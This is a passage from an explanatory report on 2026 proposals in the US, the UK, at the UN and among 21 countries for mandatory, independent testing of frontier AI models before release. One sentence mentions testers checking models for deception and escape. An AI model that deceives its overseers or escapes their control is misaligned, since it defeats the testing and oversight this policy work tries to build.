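Pressure for mandatory testing grew after the summer's incidents. On 16 September, a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Senate leaders to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. It also called for mandatory audits by independent bodies and asked Congress to leave states free to pass stricter laws. Its letter did not specify who should do the testing, so either an existing institute or private auditors could do it.

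Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a plan that Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, outlined in October. NIST, the existing institute's parent agency, would set the standards, and government and private testers would examine models continuously. An aide suggested that national security officials could test for weapons while private testers looked for deception and escape. Continuous testing would probably catch some dangers months before a release, when a developer can fix them more cheaply. Cantwell left open what would happen if a model failed a test.

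The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July by the Republican Jay Obernolte, relies more on private auditors. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the bill would require large developers to have an independent audit every year and that it also includes an emergency power. In the example, an annual audit would be little use unless it happened to fall in early March, so the government would have to use the emergency power. Under a House discussion draft described in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the American institute would license the auditors, which would leave it less time to test models itself.

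Outside the United States, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission published a joint call on 22 September. It asks for mandatory testing before release and assessment by qualified outside experts with enough access to judge the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). It also asks governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI passes agreed thresholds.

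Under these tasks, national institutes could still do the testing, and the new body would check that they and the developers followed common rules. This resembles mutual recognition with an inspector added. But the call creates no legal duty, and the United States, China, Britain, France and Japan did not sign it. Britain, France and Japan signed the weaker Paris declaration seven weeks later.

Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* that speakers at a UK parliamentary event in September called for licences for advanced AI and a statutory footing for AISI. A statutory footing could change very little or a great deal, depending on what the law says. Parliament could give the institute a permanent mandate and a duty to report, which would protect it from a future government that wanted to close it. Parliament could also give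 it a right to see models before release.

A parliamentary committee also called for an AI bill that month. Business Quarter reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come first. Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek an agreement that includes independent checks on AI. Until such an agreement leads to a law, AISI would continue testing without legal powers. Waiting has some merit, because a British rule would work better if other countries adopted it too. But Britain could give AISI a right of access now, and would then have some experience to share with other countries.

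On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. A new UN body could hardly hire and train its own testers in that time, so it would probably have to rely on the national institutes at first. It would then have the same trouble getting access as they do, unless the developers' home governments agreed to require it.
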